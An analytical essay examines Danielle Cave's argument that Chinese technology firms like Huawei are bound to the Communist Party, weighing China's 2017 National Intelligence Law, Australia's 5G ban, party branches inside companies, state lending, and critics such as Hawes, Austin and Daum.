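# Danielle Cave on Chinese Technology Companies, the Communist Party and Digital Authoritarianism

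## What does Danielle Cave argue about Chinese technology companies?

Danielle Cave is an Australian analyst of technology and foreign policy. Since 2018 she has argued that governments should not treat Chinese technology companies as ordinary commercial suppliers, because Chinese law, party organisations inside the companies and state money tie them to the Chinese Communist Party. She first made this argument about Huawei, which makes telephone-network equipment, when Australia was choosing suppliers for its 5G mobile network. She and her co-authors then extended the argument to companies that sell cameras, drones, speech recognition and video apps around the world.

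Most of this work came out of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Cave had earlier been a research associate at the Lowy Institute in Sydney, whose short biography, *Danielle Cave*, also lists her as a doctoral scholar at the Australian National University. In 2018 she was a senior analyst in ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre. She told Chia (2018), in *Danielle Cave, Senior Analyst, International Cyber Policy Centre, Australian Strategic Policy Institute*, that she worked on how cyberspace and technology interact with foreign policy and national security. UNSW Canberra's conference programme *The Athena Series* (2025) lists her as ASPI's Director of Executive, Strategy and Research in April 2025. Two months later ASPI advertised for a permanent Director of Research and Strategy in its *Position Description* (2025). The advertisement doesn't mention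 an outgoing director, but the similar titles suggest that Cave had left the job or was about to.

Most of the argument Cave makes under her own name appears in two articles on The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. *Huawei highlights China’s expansion dilemma* came out in June 2018, two months before the Australian government shut Huawei out of 5G, and *Australia and the great Huawei debate* (2019) defends that decision a year later. Between the two, Cave replied to Greg Austin, who had written that supporters of a ban had not looked at all the available information. In *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia’s 5G network*, also in The Strategist, she agreed with him on that one point but rejected his broader argument, and turned to a reported data breach in Addis Ababa.

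The larger publications are joint work. Cave, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping China's technology giants*, published a report and a public database in April 2019 that traced the foreign business of 12 companies; Samantha Hoffman, Alex Joske, Fergus Ryan and Elise Thomas were the co-authors. In November Cave, Ryan and Xu, in *Mapping more of China's tech giants*, added 11 more entries, mostly in artificial intelligence and surveillance. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was among them, as was the drone maker DJI. (BeiDou, the Chinese government's satellite navigation system, is on the list too, which is why the authors speak of 23 "companies and organisations".)

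### ASPI and its funders

The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 and owns it outright. The defence minister appoints its council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. Cave accurately described it to Chia as "government and industry funded". ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) lists income of A$14.3 million. The Department of Defence gave A$4 million for the Canberra office and A$2.5 million for one in Washington. Including project money from other federal bodies, the Australian Government supplied about two-thirds of ASPI's income.

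Foreign governments gave another A$1.4 million. More than half of that, about A$792,000, came from the US State Department for projects on data research, cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property and "persuasive technology". The State Department also helped fund the November 2019 mapping report, according to the report's acknowledgements. The companies on the 2024–25 list include Cisco, which competes with Huawei in selling network equipment. Cisco paid A$100,000 for a project on "high-risk" vendors in the Asia-Pacific, meaning suppliers that a government judges too exposed to a foreign state to trust in critical networks.

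ASPI maintains that having a range of funders protects its independence, and it points to its internal and external peer review. Anyone can check the Chinese laws Cave cites, regardless of who funded her work, but funding is more likely to influence which subjects get studied. Cave complained about this in a 2021 article listed in Open Forum's *Archived Article(s) by Author*, where she wrote that the best think-tank research is often work no one will fund.

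### The Chinese background

Analysts call China a party-state because the Communist Party directs the government, the courts and the security services together. Its control of the courts matters most to companies, because a firm that receives an unwelcome order from the authorities cannot appeal to an independent judge. The party also has gentler ways to get companies to comply. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists industrial-policy opportunities for firms that cooperate, regulatory crackdowns, party branches inside companies, and "golden shares", which are small state holdings that carry special rights.

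Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment when Cave wrote about it in 2018. It calls itself a private company owned by its employees. Australia had kept it out of the national broadband network in 2012, so the 5G decision was its second exclusion. Huawei could still do other business in the country, and Cave notes that it did a lot.

Digital authoritarianism is an authoritarian government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. In a report on Chinese data-driven technology, the National Endowment for Democracy (NED 2025), a foundation that the US Congress funds, describes facial-recognition cameras and "city brains", which merge many streams of urban data, and warns that the authorities may use them to stop protests before they begin. The worry about exports is that a foreign police force that buys the equipment may also adopt the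 practices. Cave and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that most of the companies they had mapped were selling abroad what the Chinese authorities had long used at home, above all on Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

### The argument step by step

Cave makes her case in pieces, across articles and reports with different co-authors. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence agencies and to keep that help secret.
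2. The Communist Party has its own organisations inside the companies.
3. The state supports the companies, through shareholdings in some and through loans that pay for their projects abroad.
4. Therefore their expansion abroad is about more than commerce.
5. The companies disclose too little for an outsider to check how independent they are.
6. A government should not let a supplier it cannot trust into a network on which the whole economy depends.
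7. Therefore governments should keep such companies out of 5G and similar infrastructure.

The legal premise rests on Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Cave credits Elsa Kania, a fellow of the same ASPI centre, with first setting out its importance in The Strategist. The premise about party organisations is Cave's own, from the 2019 article. In her 2018 article, she mentions state support only in the phrase "state-owned and state-supported companies". The details come from the November 2019 report, whose three authors point to loans from the Export–Import Bank of China and the state's part-ownership of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Cave and four colleagues drew the intermediate conclusion in their April 2019 report, where they argued that the expansion of China's technology giants was "about more than commerce" because the companies have a close relationship with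 the party. In the same introduction, they called the companies innovative and highly competitive, and credited them with bringing modern technology to hundreds of millions of people.

Most critics of Cave could accept the modest conclusion, "more than commerce". The exclusion in the last step is a stronger conclusion, and to reach it the first four steps need the two premises about trust, which are as much about Australia's tolerance for risk as about China.

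Cave seems to have felt the need for other arguments, because her case changed between the two articles. In June 2018 she relied almost entirely on the law, which she said gave the prime minister "uncompromising evidence" against Huawei and "any other Chinese company" that might want a part in 5G or other public infrastructure. On that argument, a particular firm's conduct could make no difference. By September 2019, in The Strategist, she listed the law as one risk among several, including allegations of intellectual property theft, doubts about who owns Huawei, poor engineering and the company's dealings with police in Xinjiang. She now based the decision on "risks, transparency and trust", and her target was high-risk vendors like Huawei. This argument is easier to defend but narrower, since a Chinese company with open accounts and a clean record might in principle be acceptable.

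### Compulsion, direction and transfer

People who repeat this argument often conflate three accusations. The first is that a Chinese company could not refuse a demand from Beijing. The second is that the party steers the company's ordinary decisions about products, prices and customers. The third, and most serious, is that the company has handed foreign data to Beijing. None of these implies the others. An Australian telephone company cannot refuse a valid warrant, but that does not mean that judges run it or that it has already passed on a given customer's calls. And a company under no compulsion might hand over data to win favour.

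Cave asserts that Chinese companies can be compelled to assist the state. In June 2018 she wrote in The Strategist that the law "undercuts" whatever good intentions a company may have by making clear that Chinese organisations "are expected to" assist. A year later she wrote that under such laws a foreign government "can exert extrajudicial direction", which means giving orders without going through a court. This is slightly softer than the reading at CSIS, where the law "requires all firms in China to accede" to demands for information. Cave describes an expectation and a capacity, and does not discuss what would happen to a company that refused. She also cites no case of such an order, explaining that nobody would ever acknowledge one in public. That is surely right, but it also means that the public record would look the same if Beijing had never given Huawei such an order.

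Cave suggests, without stating it, that the party has a hand in managing Huawei. A Huawei executive had said that the company had a single party branch, which met outside working hours and had no say in operations. Cave answered that "this number and explanation are not correct", cited a far higher number, and quoted the duties that the party's constitution gives its organisations in companies. She documents that the branches exist and what the party expects of them, but gives no example of a committee deciding a business question. She says that Huawei has "struggled to prove its independence from the state", which puts the burden of proof on the company. That seems reasonable for a government choosing a supplier, but it leaves open whether the party actually runs Huawei.

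Cave stops short of accusing Chinese technology companies of transferring data. The nearest thing to a test case is the African Union breach, in which data reportedly flowed every night from the organisation's headquarters to servers in Shanghai while Huawei was the main technology supplier. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that the breach had nothing to do with his company. "That may well be true," Cave wrote, before asking why a private company would not commission an independent review. She was blunter elsewhere in the same article, where she thought she had documents to support her. She wrote "That is not true" in response to Huawei's claim that it supplied Xinjiang only through third parties.

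The 2018 article is more loosely worded. Towards the end, Cave says that the state gets more intelligence when more organisations collect material for it, and she asks whether the party cares more about using companies overseas to collect intelligence or about their commercial success. She calls the system only "potentially powerful" and names no company that has taken part, but someone reading quickly could still take this as a report that the collection is under way.

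Politicians have been less careful. In his *Speech to the Australian Cyber Security Connect Summit*, the Australian senator James Paterson said that the "ostensibly 'private' companies" of China "are not really private companies at all" and are "effectively arms of the Chinese state". This is the strongest form of the claim that the state directs these companies, and it includes the claim that the state can compel them.

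Cave comes closest to calling the companies inseparable from the party in the jointly written sentence about commerce and in her own remark about Huawei's failure to prove its independence. Both claims are much weaker than Paterson's. Cave's 2018 article even depends on some separation between company and state. She writes of Chinese companies "state-owned and private", and complains that the intelligence law has put both in a difficult position by making foreigners suspicious of them. If a company were simply an arm of the state, it would have no intentions of its own for the law to undercut.

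### Later versions

The database continued, but Cave did not restate the argument in her own name. When ASPI relaunched the database in 2021, The Strategist's accompanying text, *Mapping China’s Tech Giants*, described Beijing as "refining its capacity to exert control" over the technology sector to draw strategic value from the companies' operations abroad. This shifts the emphasis slightly from compelling companies towards directing them, though "refining its capacity" suggests that the government was still developing its controls.

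By then Cave was writing about other subjects. Open Forum, an Australian policy site that carries some of her articles, has three from 2023 and 2024, about the case for a national security adviser, violence against women, and China's lead over the United States in technological research. She does not revise or withdraw the claim about companies in any of them.

ASPI as an institution has continued the argument and extended it to artificial intelligence. The Strategist's *De-risking authoritarian AI* calls the problem with Chinese AI products the same as the earlier one with 5G, since the Chinese government "has the capability to compel its companies to follow its directions". The Strategist's *Don’t let Beijing’s AI charm offensive fool us* applies the point to chatbots, to which people now confide private worries and upload work files. The most recent large study, *In whose tech we trust*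 by Bassi, Gilding and colleagues (2025), was published in November and compares how governments across the Indo-Pacific handle technology that foreigners own or control. Cave is not one of its authors.

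## Does the 2017 National Intelligence Law make Chinese firms unfit for critical networks?

Cave's June 2018 case against Huawei depends on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. In the translation she used, the article requires all organisations and citizens to "support, cooperate with, and collaborate in national intelligence work" and to keep secret any such work they know of. In return, the state promises to protect them. The duty applies only "in accordance with the law", and Article 7 sets no penalty for ignoring it, so its force depends on the surrounding articles.

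Several articles of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) strengthen the case that Chinese firms are unfit for critical networks. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to require help from organisations and citizens. Officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people, examine files, and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Article 10 lets them work abroad as well as at home. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks discipline from an employer, a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. These penalties apply mostly to individuals, and the article doesn't provide for fining a company or revoking its licence, though the prospect of its managers being detained might be enough to make it comply.

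Other articles restrain the agencies, at least on paper. Article 8 commits them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to report or sue officers who exceed their powers. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017), an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, doubted that these articles would help a company much. He noted that companies might be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and he found no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

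### Cave's argument from the statute

Much of the Australian debate in 2018 was about back doors, hidden ways into equipment that a manufacturer or a spy could use later. In The Strategist, Cave took that worry seriously but thought the law was a bigger problem, because it binds even a company that only wants to make a profit. Under the law, companies are expected to help the intelligence agencies, and a company can't remove that expectation by promising to behave. Cave thought this ruled out every Chinese supplier, whatever its record.

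This argument appeals to governments because they can use it without finding a back door or proving that anyone has done wrong. But it works only if "intelligence work" includes operations against a foreign network, if the duty still applies when a company operates abroad, and if companies cannot realistically refuse. Cave takes all three from the law's broad wording and does not argue for them.

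In the second half of the article she turns to what the law costs China. A duty that covers every organisation gives foreign customers a reason to distrust all of them, so Beijing would have to choose between the extra intelligence and its companies' success abroad. "There will be a loser," she wrote, and in Australia that year it would be Huawei. (This passage also appears under her name in a 2018 ASPI report on Huawei, which SLDinfo's *Huawei, 5G Networks* (2019) excerpted at length.)

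Events in Australia proved Cave right within ten weeks. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), makes the same case in retrospect, and lists Sweden's ban on Huawei and ZTE, India's ban on TikTok and the Swiss closure of a Chinese-owned hotel beside an airbase among the reactions to the law. Its author concedes that Chinese spying had given foreign governments enough reason for scrutiny even without the law. Indeed, Australia first excluded Huawei in 2012, five years before the law, and in the same year the US House intelligence committee declared that Huawei and ZTE could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence.

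Beijing also hasn't faced quite the choice Cave described. When Colin Hawes, a legal scholar at the University of Technology Sydney and the most thorough of the critics here, reviewed the case against Huawei (Hawes 2022), the company was still the largest maker of telecoms network equipment, with reported revenues above US$100 billion and operations in more than 170 countries. Suspicion had lost it business, particularly in rich countries, but many customers still bought from it. A government can tolerate a conflict between two aims for a long time if it loses only some of its markets as a result.

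### How far the duty reaches

Tanner thought the law was new because it moved from defence to offence. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 had obliged organisations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the 2017 law obliges them to help Chinese agencies carry out intelligence work. It doesn't define "intelligence", and Article 2 ties the term to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which covers the economy, technology and culture as well as military matters. On that reading, almost anything a telephone network carries could qualify. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 information sheet from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, similarly describes "affirmative" duties to give Chinese agencies access or to collaborate with them, though it warns readers not to rely on it for legal analysis.

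Jeremy Daum, writing for the website China Law Translate in 2024, reads the law more narrowly. He starts from Article 11, under which the agencies are supposed to collect information about conduct by foreigners, or people working with them, that endangers China's security or interests, so that the authorities can stop or punish it. This looks more like catching spies than tapping a foreign network for advantage. Daum doubts that Article 7 was ever meant to make companies actively gather or share information. He also points out that the article has no enforcement mechanism, because the penalties apply to obstruction, and that "in accordance with law" may bring in limits from other statutes, including China's personal data law. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University had similarly argued that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying.

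Daum's reading makes better sense of Article 11 than Tanner's does. But it is less reassuring for Australia than it seems, because defensive intelligence can also require data from abroad. The Ministry of State Security could easily regard a Chinese dissident in Melbourne as someone who endangers China's interests in league with foreigners. Even on Daum's narrow reading, the law would then cover the dissident's phone records. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a paper on the Canadian Security Intelligence Service website, shows how broadly such terms can be applied. Rules issued under the Counterespionage Law list "fabricating or distorting facts" among espionage-related offences, and Chinese officials and state media have used that phrase for foreign discussion of China's human rights record.

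It is less clear whether a company may simply decline. Tanner complained that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to cooperate. In *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, Cave's colleagues Hoffman and Kania (2018) looked for an answer in related legislation. Under the 2014 law, organisations "must not refuse" to provide information during a counter-espionage investigation, and the rules of November 2017 treat a refusal to assist as an intention to obstruct. This partly answers Daum, but only by analogy, because the rules concern counter-espionage. They do not settle whether an engineer's refusal to alter a base station in Sydney would count as obstruction.

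The drafting history doesn't settle the question, because specialists interpret it in opposite ways. The May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner saw the change as a concession that softened the law, though he doubted it would help companies much. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing on the law, thinks the legislators dropped the list so that no kind of organisation could claim to fall outside it.

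Huawei disputes that the duty applies to it abroad. In a May 2018 opinion for the company, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun said that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and their staff are outside the law's territorial jurisdiction. Yang (2019) reported in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* that Beijing has repeatedly said the same about Huawei's overseas business. Carlsson finds nothing in the law to stop it from covering a whole corporate group. She says a parent company in Shenzhen could instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate, and could make compliance easier by replacing local managers with Chinese citizens. Huawei also maintained that no Chinese law lets the government compel it to install back doors. Hoffman and Kania accepted that this may be "technically correct" but thought the company had missed the point, because provisions this vague can justify much that they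 don't mention.

Despite the dispute, there is a surprising amount of agreement. Daum accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever Article 7 means. Carlsson writes that the obligation to help comes from basic power relations and custom, and that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens. The Canadian paper likewise treats the law largely as official sanction for a long-standing practice. It adds that the practice matters more now that companies such as Huawei have gone global, because enlisting them gives the agencies access to foreign governments. If all this is right, Cave's conclusion about the pressure on Chinese companies can stand, but Article 7 is not the "uncompromising evidence" she took it for. It puts the state's expectation of help in writing, but doesn't show how often the agencies ask or what they ask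 for.

People still confuse a legal duty to help intelligence services with evidence of having helped. In December 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe remarked that Chinese law requires every Chinese national to share information with the intelligence services, and the *New York Times* reported that he had "broadly confirmed" one woman's ties to Chinese intelligence. Clarke (2026), in *No, New York Times*, objected that, by that logic, the remark would confirm such ties for all Chinese nationals. The same objection applies to companies, because a general duty to help, even an absolute one, does not show which of them has helped.

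### Austin's objection

Greg Austin, the critic Cave replied to in 2018, thought a government doesn't need such a law. Three weeks after her article, he argued in The Strategist's *The campaign against Huawei* (2018) that if Washington wanted a back door in American equipment, it would simply get consent from people at the top of the company. His example was PRISM, through which the US National Security Agency took communications from Google and other American firms, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked.

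PRISM is an awkward example, since it ran under a statute that allows the US government to compel providers to help. Austin's general point, that governments can enlist companies without a law, still stands, and Carlsson's remark about power relations supports it. But it is a poor defence of Huawei. If Beijing can enlist the company without a law, Huawei would be no safer if the National People's Congress repealed Article 7. Austin's point does undermine the reasoning Cave used in 2018 to reach her conclusion. Article 7 was supposed to distinguish Chinese suppliers from others, and if any government can informally enlist its own manufacturers, Cave needs another reason to treat China differently.

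There are such reasons. *TikTok* (2024), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an American group that studies online influence, argues that foreign ownership is not a security threat in itself, but that Beijing's combination of legal and extra-legal power over companies based in China is unique. Tanner notes that American companies have often gone to court against intelligence demands, whereas the Chinese law has no comparable procedure. Australia also has a plainer reason: the United States is its ally, and a government that must be exposed to some country's spies can sensibly prefer an ally's. These arguments are about political systems and alliances, and a reader could accept them without relying on the National Intelligence Law.

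Austin also made an argument that is harder for Cave to answer. He advised buyers to assume that all equipment might be compromised, whatever its country of origin, and to build systems that stay secure regardless. He was willing to assume that Huawei's products contained back doors, "either by design or by error", but thought they would yield a minuscule share of China's high-grade intelligence, because Chinese and American agencies could already read most unencrypted Australian traffic. He may well be right about how little China would gain by listening. Cave's later article in The Strategist offers a partial reply, that governments must protect the integrity and availability of data as well as its confidentiality. They must therefore also worry about someone altering traffic or cutting it off, which Austin's estimate doesn't cover.

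### The ban and Cave's defence of it

The Australian government announced its decision in August 2018 without naming Huawei or ZTE. Scott Morrison, then acting home affairs minister, and the communications minister, Mitch Fifield, said the risk came from suppliers that were likely to receive "extrajudicial directions" from a foreign government that conflicted with Australian law. According to the news agency report in Hong Kong Free Press, they added that no combination of technical controls would reduce the risk enough.

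This reasoning is broader than the argument Cave made in June. An extrajudicial direction does not have to rest on Article 7 or any other statute, so the case for the ban would hold even if Daum reads the law correctly. Hoffman and Kania understood it this way, and pointed to the party's channels inside companies as well as to the law. The standard of proof is also low, since a vendor need only be *likely* to receive such orders.

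The ministers were pessimistic about technical controls because of the design of 5G. In earlier networks, an operator could keep a supplier it distrusted at the edge, in the antennas and base stations near the customer, and out of the core, which routes traffic and manages accounts. Mike Burgess, who ran the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, advised that this distinction "collapses" in 5G, so that a threat anywhere in the network threatens all of it.

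Cave's 2019 defence of the ban rested on risk, transparency and trust, and the three arguments depended on one another. She argued that the risks were greater than Australia would accept. It was also so hard to get straight answers from Huawei that governments had to investigate it themselves, which she said they didn't have to do with Ericsson and Nokia. A government that could neither accept the risks nor check them had to rely on trust, which in her view Huawei had not earned. She also rejected Austin's hint that Canberra had acted under American pressure, citing former prime minister Malcolm Turnbull, who said he was the one who had urged Donald Trump to take 5G more seriously.

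This test is harder to apply than a blanket rule because Cave doesn't say how much disclosure would have been enough, and a critic could fairly suspect that no amount would have been. Carlsson reads the Intelligence Law as also covering the Chinese branches of foreign companies, though not their parents abroad, so a European manufacturer with engineers in China has some of the same exposure as a Chinese one.

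Cave concluded that, on the available evidence, the ban was "the only possible decision". Britain had decided otherwise on much the same evidence. Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019), published in the same month as her article, describes a British view that the risks were manageable and the benefits worth keeping, but doubts that Huawei could resist a demand under Chinese law. The British government gave up that position in July 2020, after American sanctions disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, and ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The reversal vindicates Cave's preference, but a new problem with the supply of components prompted it, not a change in the Intelligence Law.

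### Potential and actual harm

Until then Britain had relied on the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, where specialists examined the company's hardware and software for weaknesses. The centre's findings are Hawes's main evidence. Its reports criticised Huawei's engineering year after year and required the company to repair defects. Yet the 2019 report recorded that the National Cyber Security Centre, the responsible British agency, did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". Hawes argues that since the most intensive public scrutiny Huawei had undergone found no sabotage, the bans rest on potential rather than demonstrated harm.

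Cave had already objected to the British model. The centre's mandate was purely technical, so it could not address a foreign government's power over the supplier. Its findings on Huawei were getting worse, and Ian Levy, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, had said that vulnerabilities were much more likely in Huawei's equipment than in its competitors'. She also objected that the arrangement gave the most troublesome large vendor free expert advice on improving its products.

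The British finding supports both Hawes and Cave, who are partly addressing different questions. It is evidence against the accusation that Huawei had already planted back doors for Beijing. But it concerns only the defects that the testers identified, so Hawes goes somewhat too far when he concludes that the agency had detected no state interference in any Huawei product used in Britain. Austin, who opposed the ban, had cited a Norwegian study that found back doors are often very difficult to detect. Careless engineering is also dangerous, because an intelligence service can exploit an accidental hole as easily as a deliberate one. And inspecting today's software cannot reveal what a supplier might be ordered to do in a crisis five years from now, which was Cave's concern from the start.

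The best-known allegation of harm in Australia is weak. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians had used a software update in 2012 to put malicious code into the network of a major Australian telecommunications company. Hawes points out that investigators arrived too late to recover more than fragments of the code, that Optus and TPG Telecom denied any such compromise, and that Telstra had never installed Huawei equipment in its networks. Bloomberg's reporters found no evidence that Huawei's senior leadership knew of the attack. Even if the story is true, it describes agents acting without the company's knowledge, who would not have needed Article 7 or management's consent.

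Hawes also disputes that Chinese companies would obey. He argues that private and state-owned firms regularly resist party policies when their commercial interests are at stake, and that handing source code to the intelligence services could destroy a company like Huawei. The incentive to refuse is real, and Cave assumes it in her own dilemma. But resistance to party policy in general is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a secret demand from the Ministry of State Security, and neither Hawes nor Cave gives an example of a company refusing one.

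A government would need evidence of espionage to punish Huawei for it, but when choosing a supplier for a network that will run for decades, it can reasonably act on a risk, as any buyer does. Hoffman and Kania defended the ban on this ground, writing that the issue was prudence and not guilt. Hawes largely agrees, allowing that keeping Huawei out of 5G "may be prudent" and saying that his criticism does not mean Australia should let its equipment in. He objects that the ban creates a false sense of security while criminals and hostile states break into networks that contain no Huawei equipment. He would prefer full encryption of network data, which the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have resisted so that their own police and spies can read it. Encryption would protect the content of calls from a hostile supplier, but it would not keep the network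 running if that supplier shut it down.

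## Do party committees and state support give the party control of companies?

By 2019 Cave was relying less on the Intelligence Law and more on evidence about Huawei itself, including the Communist Party's presence inside it. A party organisation within a company might give the party a say in ordinary business decisions, even if no law obliged the company to do anything. Whether it does depends largely on who runs the party organisation.

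### How a firm gets a party branch

Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, a Hoover Institution report, reads the party's constitution as requiring a party organisation wherever three or more full members work. Hawes, in *Why is Huawei So Strange?*, a chapter of his book on Chinese corporations, says the requirement applies when three members ask for one. Article 19 of the Company Law then requires the firm to provide "the necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities. Larger firms have many party branches under a committee led by a secretary. Hawes says that the management of a private firm appoints the committee, and that founders often make themselves secretary to prevent a rival centre of power.

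Cave quotes Article 32 of the party constitution, which requires these organisations to encourage people to resist "unacceptable practices" and to fight violations of party discipline or state law. Johnson adds that they must carry out the party's policies and "exercise leadership". In private firms, however, the constitution gives them leadership of bodies such as the trade union and the Communist Youth League. It reserves the power to decide major business questions for party committees in state-owned enterprises.

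Party members also swear to carry out the party's decisions and protect its secrets, so even where a company's party branch does very little, some managers have promised to obey the party. Johnson points out that this oath can conflict with members' duties to their employer. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is a party member.

### What Cave's figures show about Huawei

The Huawei executive who spoke of a single party branch also said a retired employee ran it and that it looked after "staff social issues". Cave replied in The Strategist that in 2007, according to Chinese-language sources, Huawei had more than 300 branches and 12,000 party members. That is about 40 members per branch. *Much ado about Huawei (part 2)*, published in The Strategist in 2018, had already given the branch and membership figures, and also listed 56 "general branches" between the committee and the ordinary branches.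 Hawes puts the members at around 14% of the workforce, up from about 10% in 2000.

These figures refute the claim that there was one branch. The executive may have meant the single committee at the top, but even then the rest of the description was wrong. Zhou Daiqi, party secretary since 2009, was no retired employee. He was Huawei's chief ethics and compliance officer and sat on its supervisory board. (His predecessor, Chen Zhufang, did retire, and the executive may have been thinking of her.)

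The figures can't show whether the branches influenced operations. The twelve thousand members might have passed the party's instructions to management, or they might have been engineers who joined at university and attended a few meetings a year. The count was also twelve years old when Cave used it.

Zhou's own activities are better evidence. The Strategist reported in 2018 that he often represented Huawei as its party secretary, including at the signing of an agreement with a city government to build a cloud data centre. That is company business, so the party post was not as separate from management as the executive had claimed. But it isn't clear whether the party was using Huawei or Huawei was using the party post. City officials may prefer to deal with a party secretary, which would give a company that wants their contracts a reason to send one.

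Hawes, who thinks the suspicion of Huawei is mostly unfounded, agrees with Cave that the company has explained itself badly. He calls its denials vague and says it should publish what its Communist Party branch does and who leads it, as other large private firms in China do.

### Hawes's case that companies run the branches

Hawes is a research associate of the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The institute opened in 2014 with a large donation from Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese property developer then living in Sydney. In his 2022 article for the institute, Hawes does not say who funds it now. Most of his evidence comes from other scholars.

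Survey evidence suggests that owners have taken control of the party branches in their firms. Hawes reports that in a 2010 national survey, almost 70% of private entrepreneurs who belonged to the party were the party secretaries of their own firms. Most branches met only once every three to six months, and 15% of firms held no regular party meetings. In another survey, 0.4% of entrepreneurs thought a party branch was essential to their business.

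Hawes also disputes that the party has been spreading through the private sector under Xi Jinping. By his reading of the party's annual statistics, the number of private firms with party organisations rose between 2013 and 2016, then fell by about 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019. This implies a drop from roughly 1.9 million to 1.5 million. *Has the Communist Party of China increased its control over private corporations?* (Hawes 2022) puts the share of all private firms with a branch at around 7%, compared with press estimates of 68%.

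This argument works well against the claim that a party committee runs every Chinese business, but less well against Cave, who was writing about a few very large companies. Most private firms are small, so a fall in the national total could come entirely from workshops and restaurants. Hawes accepts that the largest corporations keep their branches, and The Strategist found in 2018 that nearly every major technology company had one. The 70% figure predates Xi and can be read in two ways. An owner who is also party secretary can keep the branch from interfering, but by taking the post he also accepts party discipline.

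A Lowy Institute article quotes Xu Zewei, who founded the financial technology company 91finance, as saying that party-building "has always been very good for corporate development". This supports Hawes's view that firms use their party branches for their own ends. However, the same article reports that people now regard active party committees in private firms as mandatory, which fits Cave's view better.

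Huawei's party branch is more active than most. Hawes describes it as a motivational training centre, where divisions of the company hold "self-criticism" sessions about their mistakes. Mao used self-criticism as a harsh political weapon, but Ren compared Huawei's version to hitting employees a hundred times with a soft pillow. Hawes's conclusion that the branch's role "is not a political one" goes too far, since he also reports that it promotes Xi's campaigns and that Huawei has to make sure its employees don't challenge party rule. Spreading the party's message among tens of thousands of engineers is a political role, even if the branch never discusses the company's equipment.

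Greg Austin had argued in The Strategist in 2018 that the party branches were irrelevant to spying. If China wanted to plant a back door through a company, he wrote, the party cell "would not be in the chain of command". He gave no source, but the claim is plausible, because an intelligence service would be unlikely to share a secret operation with a committee with thousands of members. It would go to the few managers or engineers it needed. Austin added that members of the cell would report on internal security matters to the Ministry of Public Security. This is an important concession, because on his account the party organisation gives the police informants inside the company, even though it doesn't direct espionage.

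### Loans and shareholdings

State support gives the party influence in a different way. Much of this support comes from policy banks such as the Export–Import Bank of China, whose loans Cave and two colleagues had cited in November 2019. The Chinese government set up these banks in 1994 to lend for purposes it chooses. Hawes explains how such lending helped Huawei abroad. When an operator in a poor country wants a network it can't afford, a Chinese bank lends it the purchase price and pays the money directly to Huawei. Huawei's staff install the equipment, and the operator repays the bank from its revenue. Huawei gets its money early, the bank carries much of the risk, and the Chinese government gains goodwill in a country whose support it wants.

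The bank's loans can influence Huawei's behaviour even if the bank has no seat on its board. Managers who hope for another loan have good reason to bid for contracts in countries where Beijing wants closer ties, and to avoid offending the ministries behind the banks. They can still choose their own products, staff and prices. Hawes accepts that government priorities have influenced Huawei's business decisions, but he denies that this makes it a state-controlled company. His view seems right, and is roughly what Cave and her co-authors meant by "more than commerce".

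It is harder to say how much Huawei depended on state support. By 2012 it had relationships with ten Chinese banks and twenty-three international ones. Between 2004 and 2016 it raised about 30 billion yuan, or US$4.25 billion, from its own employees. Hawes also notes that the US government supports Boeing through its export bank, and that the French and Swedish governments have provided soft loans for Alcatel and Ericsson, Huawei's direct competitors. Export credit alone is therefore a poor reason to single out Chinese suppliers.

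During the 1990s, Huawei also influenced the state. The company set up 27 joint ventures and sold stakes in them to staff and officials from more than 170 state telecom branches and local governments. In some years the investors earned returns of up to 70%, which gave them a personal interest in buying Huawei's equipment. The ventures also gave Huawei access to cheap state credit that private firms could rarely get. Although Huawei had won over many local officials, it had to unwind the ventures after the central government banned telecom officials from running such sidelines.

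In *CCP Inc. in Malaysia*, a CSIS case study of Huawei and Alibaba, Boland finds that ties to the state both support and constrain these companies. According to the full report (reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2022), financial and diplomatic "safety nets" from the party-state helped them grow abroad. The same ties later hurt them, as foreign governments turned against Huawei and Beijing turned against its own technology sector.

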